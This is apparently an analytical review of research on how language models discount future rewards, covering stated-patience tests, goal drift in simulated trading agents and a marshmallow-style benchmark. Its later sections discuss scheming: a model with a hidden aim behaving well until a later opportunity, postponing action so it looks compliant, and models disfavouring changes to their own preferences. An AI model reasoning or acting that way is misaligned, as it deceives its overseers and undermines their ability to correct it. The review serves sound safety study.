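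Mazeika and colleagues also left out models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve, so the finding applies only to the more coherent ones. One payment was always immediate, so the answers can't show a preference reversal, just as the answers to Thaler's 1981 questions can't.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found much less order in the choices of small models that anyone can download, tested with delays of up to six months. A chooser who discounts at all should want a larger premium for a longer wait. Most of the models didn't follow this pattern, and Qwen3-4B accepted a *smaller* premium for a longer wait when it wrote out its reasoning first. The slightly larger Qwen3-8B followed the pattern most clearly.

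Some of Tak and colleagues' questions delayed both payments, for example by two and four weeks instead of zero and two, which is the right way to look for static reversals. But the formula they fitted to the answers uses only the premium and the gap between the payments. It therefore has stationarity built in, because its prediction is the same whether the first payment is due today or in a month.

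### Patient in one test, impatient in another

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave four models a standard 27-question test of human discounting. The models' discount rates (k) were between 0.0016 and 0.0025 per day, five to eight times lower than the 0.013 measured for people in an earlier study. A reward loses half its value in 77 days at a rate of 0.013 and in 625 days at 0.0016. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report the models' rates as three to eight times lower than the human one, but the figure of three comes from telling a model to play a heroin user.

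They then tried a second method on the two Qwen models. For each question, they varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, until the model changed its choice.

| | k from the standard test | Median k from varying the sum | Mean k from varying the sum | Questions with a switching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.018 | 0.076 | 26 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.057 | 0.084 | 8 of 27 |

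The same models now looked less patient than people. A few extreme answers account for the very high means, but even the medians are above the human figure. Some individual choices were also strange. When it reasoned before answering, Qwen3-4B took $31 immediately over $620 in a week, which under hyperbolic discounting implies a k above 2.7 per day. Qwen3-8B, playing the heroin user, chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had at once, and its output gave the reason that the delay might help with impulse control.

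Two 2025 studies found similar problems in other models. *Artificial Finance* compared seven models with people in 53 countries and found that the models clustered at the patient end. But for four of them the estimated delta was above 1, which would mean that rewards become more valuable the longer they take to arrive. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, by Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, gave 12 models a list of choices involving about 20 cents and told them to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both designed to reason before answering, changed their choices by nearly as much as the list allowed. GPT-4o moved in the wrong direction. Some models gave the same answer in every condition, and others answered the same question inconsistently.

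So the low rates are not good evidence that models are patient. A stable preference should stay the same when the method changes, and here even the comparison with people depended on the method.

### A payment that comes too late

Newer and larger models do much better when a question has a correct answer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and in most versions stated a date by which the result would matter. If that date was one to five years away, only the smaller payment could arrive in time. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 always or nearly always chose the smaller payment, while Qwen3-4B chose it 24% of the time. A later version of Qwen3-4B scored 50%, but only because it almost always took whichever option was listed first.

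The Claude models switched from the smaller payment to the larger one at a horizon of exactly ten years. Rios-Sialer and colleagues think this shows that the models succeeded by following a crude rule, but the larger payment arrives at ten years, so a model that understood the deadline would switch there too. Moving that payment to year seven would distinguish the two explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers when the question gave no deadline are better evidence of a shortcut. It chose the ten-year payment 94% of the time when that option was listed second and 17% when it was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7 chose it about 94% of the time in either order.

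This test measures a model's ability to make choices that fit a stated goal, rather than its patience. An agent needs this ability to carry out a long plan, and the strongest models now have it, at least for simple questions.

### Where the curve might come from

Language models learn from human writing, including accounts of the experiments described in earlier sections. A model's answers could therefore fit a hyperbolic discount curve because it writes what a person would probably answer, even if nothing in the model corresponds to wanting money sooner.

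Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this explanation in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They asked 12 older models six questions about preferences, including one that tested for static reversals. Claude 3 Opus mostly gave the typical human answer to four of the six, while its predecessor, Claude 2, did so for only one. On questions about probability and evidence, by contrast, the more advanced models gave more accurate and less human-like answers. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback partly explains the human-like preferences. Telling a model to think like a rational investor made its answers somewhat less human-like.

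Simple copying of human answers doesn't explain why the standard test gave such low discount rates, but models are also trained on financial advice, which mostly recommends waiting. The heroin-user role shows how different kinds of text could affect a model's answers differently. In the standard test, the role raised k by a factor of 1.6 in both Qwen models, close to the real difference between patients and other people. When Qwen3-8B reasoned aloud in the same role, it talked about recovery and chose to wait on 22 of the 27 questions.

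Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found that changing the internal activity of a version of Qwen3-4B at certain layers could make it more than three times as likely, in relative terms, to favour a long-term answer over a short-term one. The model's answers therefore depend partly on an internal signal about time, though a model that only imitated people would need such a signal too.

Errors in valuation are another possible cause. Enke and colleagues asked people about shrunken sums with no delay involved, and the answers still formed a hyperbolic curve. Researchers could ask a language model the same questions, and if its answers also formed a hyperbola, time could not be the cause.

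It isn't always clear whose patience the questions measure. In *EconEvals* (2025), the model chooses on a user's behalf between $100 now and a later sum. A model that compares the offer with ordinary interest rates is giving sensible advice, but its choices would be little evidence of how it would treat a delayed goal of its own.

### A second conversation has no plan to abandon

All of these tests use separate questions at a single point in time. With the right questions, they could reveal static reversals, but they can't show a model abandoning a plan.

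Repeating the questions a month later wouldn't fix this. A model's parameters stay the same until its developer updates them, and a test conversation normally starts with no memory of earlier ones. The model is therefore time invariant almost by construction, and should give the same answer to the same question on any date, apart from random variation. By Halevy's argument, a static reversal would then imply a dynamic one. In January the model would choose $110 on day 31 over $100 on day 30, and in a new conversation on day 30 it would choose the $100. But it wouldn't be breaking a plan, because it would have started the second conversation without one.

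Before each action in a long task, an agent processes text called its context, which includes its earlier plan and a record of what has happened since. This text may help the agent keep to the plan or lead it to depart from it, so researchers have to watch the agent over many steps to find out which.

Stated preferences may also be a poor guide to what an agent does. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) used 15 standard tests to measure models' concern for themselves, others, equality and the environment. The results didn't consistently predict how the models played three games in which those concerns conflicted. Behaviour in one game was a better guide to behaviour in the others. The study didn't cover stated patience, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to predict behaviour any better.

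### Nineteen minutes with a marshmallow

Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, came closer to testing models over time. They adapted the marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one sweet immediately or wait for two. At each simulated minute, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could eat the marshmallow for a reward of 1 or keep waiting. If it lasted to the end, it got a reward of 2.

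In 19,200 runs, 12.5% of agents ate at the first opportunity, another 11.6% ate later, and 75.9% waited to the end. Most agents had instructions to play a character, such as a child or someone who craves sweets, and these instructions had large effects. Nearly all agents without a character waited to the end.

Hyperbolic discounting predicts that no agent should wait at first and eat later, although the agents that did so look like people who gave in to temptation. With D minutes to go, waiting is worth 2/(1 + kD) and eating is worth 1. The value of waiting rises as D shrinks, so an agent that waits in the first minute should wait in every later one. A reversal requires the smaller reward to be some way off when the agent makes its plan, but here it was available from the start.

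Other factors must explain why the later eaters ate. Some could see other agents eating, which raised the odds that they would eat too. Manakina and colleagues also required some agents to ask themselves a question every minute, which raised the odds of eating by 42% compared with leaving it optional. Random variation may explain the rest.

Even a small chance of lapsing at each step adds up. Among agents that waited at first, the average chance of eating was a little under 1% per minute. An agent with a 0.75% chance of lapsing at each step has less than a 50% chance of getting through 100 steps, even if it never discounts the future.

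### Drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied a more realistic task. Their agents managed a simulated share portfolio with a stated goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in it. In one version, the agents received 30 quarters of news and emails that favoured the opposite goal, maximising profit, but no order to change goals. Other runs swapped the two goals.

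Arike and colleagues measured goal drift as the fall in the share of the budget that went into stocks suited to the agent's goal. If an agent put 80% into them without pressure and 60% with it, the drift was 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, the four models drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and by 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal", and that it should ignore the other one, reduced drift in every case. With these stronger instructions, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

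The scoring exaggerates small drift. Arike and colleagues counted any movement in the right direction as zero before they averaged the runs, so an agent equally likely to land 10 percentage points above or below its normal share would have an average drift of 0.05. This effect is far too small to explain scores above 0.5.

None of this drift is hyperbolic discounting, because neither goal paid off sooner than the other. At least three other things could make an agent leave its goal:

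- It may have treated the emails as new instructions. An employee whose investors keep asking for profit might reasonably decide that the firm's aims have changed. The stronger prompt removed this ambiguity as well as reminding the agent of its goal, so its success doesn't prove that the agents had forgotten anything.
- It may have lost track of the goal. Researchers could check this by asking the agent to state its goal just before it acts.
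- It may have continued the pattern in the recent text. Arike and colleagues found that drift went together with a growing tendency to do this as the context became longer.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) has good evidence for the third explanation. It reports that more recent agents strongly resist the same kind of pressure, but often carry on drifting when they take over a record in which a weaker agent has already drifted. Such an agent can't have changed its mind during the earlier steps, because it didn't take them.

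Abels and colleagues offer a statistical way to separate such causes. Their model has one parameter for how much an agent discounts, and others for how often it looks only one step ahead, repeats its last action or acts at random. An agent that usually plans to the end but occasionally looks only one step ahead will sometimes drop a plan, even though what it values hasn't changed.

To find a true change of preference, an experimenter would have to test an agent for a dynamic reversal within a single task. The agent would have to receive no relevant new information between the two choices and recall its first choice correctly. None of these experiments met all of these conditions.

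### A hidden aim and a later opportunity

Plan keeping matters most for safety if a model has aims that its developers don't know about. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith analysed what he calls scheming, in which a model behaves well during training because it expects this to help it gain power later. Such a model needs an aim that extends beyond the training episode, and it has to give up whatever it could gain by acting sooner. Arike and colleagues point out that scheming becomes much more dangerous if a model can pursue a deceptive goal coherently over a long period.

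If the model discounts hyperbolically, its plan can fail in two ways. One is an early grab, in which the model plans to pass up a small gain for a larger one later but takes the small one when it arrives, like the chooser in the first section who took the 60.

The other failure is endless postponement, which can happen when acting has an immediate downside and a delayed benefit. Suppose the downside is 10, perhaps because acting is risky, and the benefit starts at 25 and falls by 2 with every step of delay. A model without present bias acts immediately. The table shows the value of each option for a model with a beta of 0.5 and a delta of 1.

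| Step | Benefit if it acts now | Value of acting now | Value of acting at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 23 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 19 | −0.5 | 3.5 |

A naive model plans at every step to act at the next one, so it never acts. A sophisticated model correctly predicts that it would never act from step 4 onwards, so it acts at step 3.

An early grab does some harm, but it reveals the hidden aim to the people in charge, probably before the model has had its best opportunity. Endless postponement does no harm while it lasts, and from outside it looks exactly like good behaviour. But the model still has the aim, and a change in circumstances could end the delay. If the naive model learned at step 2 that this was its last chance, it would act, because 1.5 is better than nothing.

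The experiment closest to such a plan involved no deception. In another version of the trading simulation, Arike and colleagues told agents to pursue a temporary goal, such as profit, and to return to their main goal once the fund had reached a certain size, which the agents had to notice themselves. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more they drifted from the main goal afterwards, including by failing to sell shares they no longer had a reason to hold. This resembles postponement more than taking a reward early, although the likely cause is habit. A model that behaves well for a long time as a means to something else might likewise carry on behaving well. But these models were from 2024, and it would be unwise to rely on newer ones having the same weakness.

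### What could hold the plan together

A model that aims for an outcome regardless of when it happens has no reason to reverse its preference as the date approaches. Mazeika and colleagues found some signs of aims like this. They asked models to compare situations that had different probabilities of leading to good or bad final results. Larger models' answers were more consistent with valuing the earlier situations for what they led to, and this pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, which could give a model a motive to protect a plan. These were stated preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues stress that they don't show models resisting changes to their values. The trading agents also had aims of this kind and drifted anyway, so such an aim removes one cause of failure but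 doesn't remove forgetting or habit.

Foresight could also help, since the table shows that the sophisticated model acts where the naive one doesn't. When the risk is taking a reward too early, foresight helps only if the model can also bind itself or resolve to wait. No experiment in this section compared a model's prediction of its own later choice with the choice it then made, which is how Augenblick and Rabin measured foresight in people.

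A plan that spans many conversations also needs memory. Without it, a model would have to decide afresh each time whether to act, and if every situation looked the same, it would keep reaching the same answer, even if that answer was "not yet". Written notes could carry a plan from one conversation to the next. The stronger prompt in the trading simulation shows that a clear written goal can keep an agent pursuing that goal, but *Inherited Goal Drift* shows that a written record can also pass on another agent's mistakes. People can also read notes, which is a disadvantage if the plan is meant to be hidden.

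*Inherited Goal Drift* also suggests that the risk from deception is currently limited because agents cannot hold a goal over long contexts. Its results indicate that this protection is weakening, since the recent agents held their goal well under direct pressure.

Low discounting makes reversals rarer but doesn't rule them out. A hyperbolic chooser prefers an immediate 60 to a delayed 100 only if the delay is longer than 2/(3k). With the human k of 0.013 per day, that is 51 days. For Qwen3-4B, it is 267 days according to the standard test but only 37 according to the median from the second method. Both Qwen3-4B figures come from offers of imaginary money, which may have little to do with how a model would treat a delay to a goal it was already pursuing.
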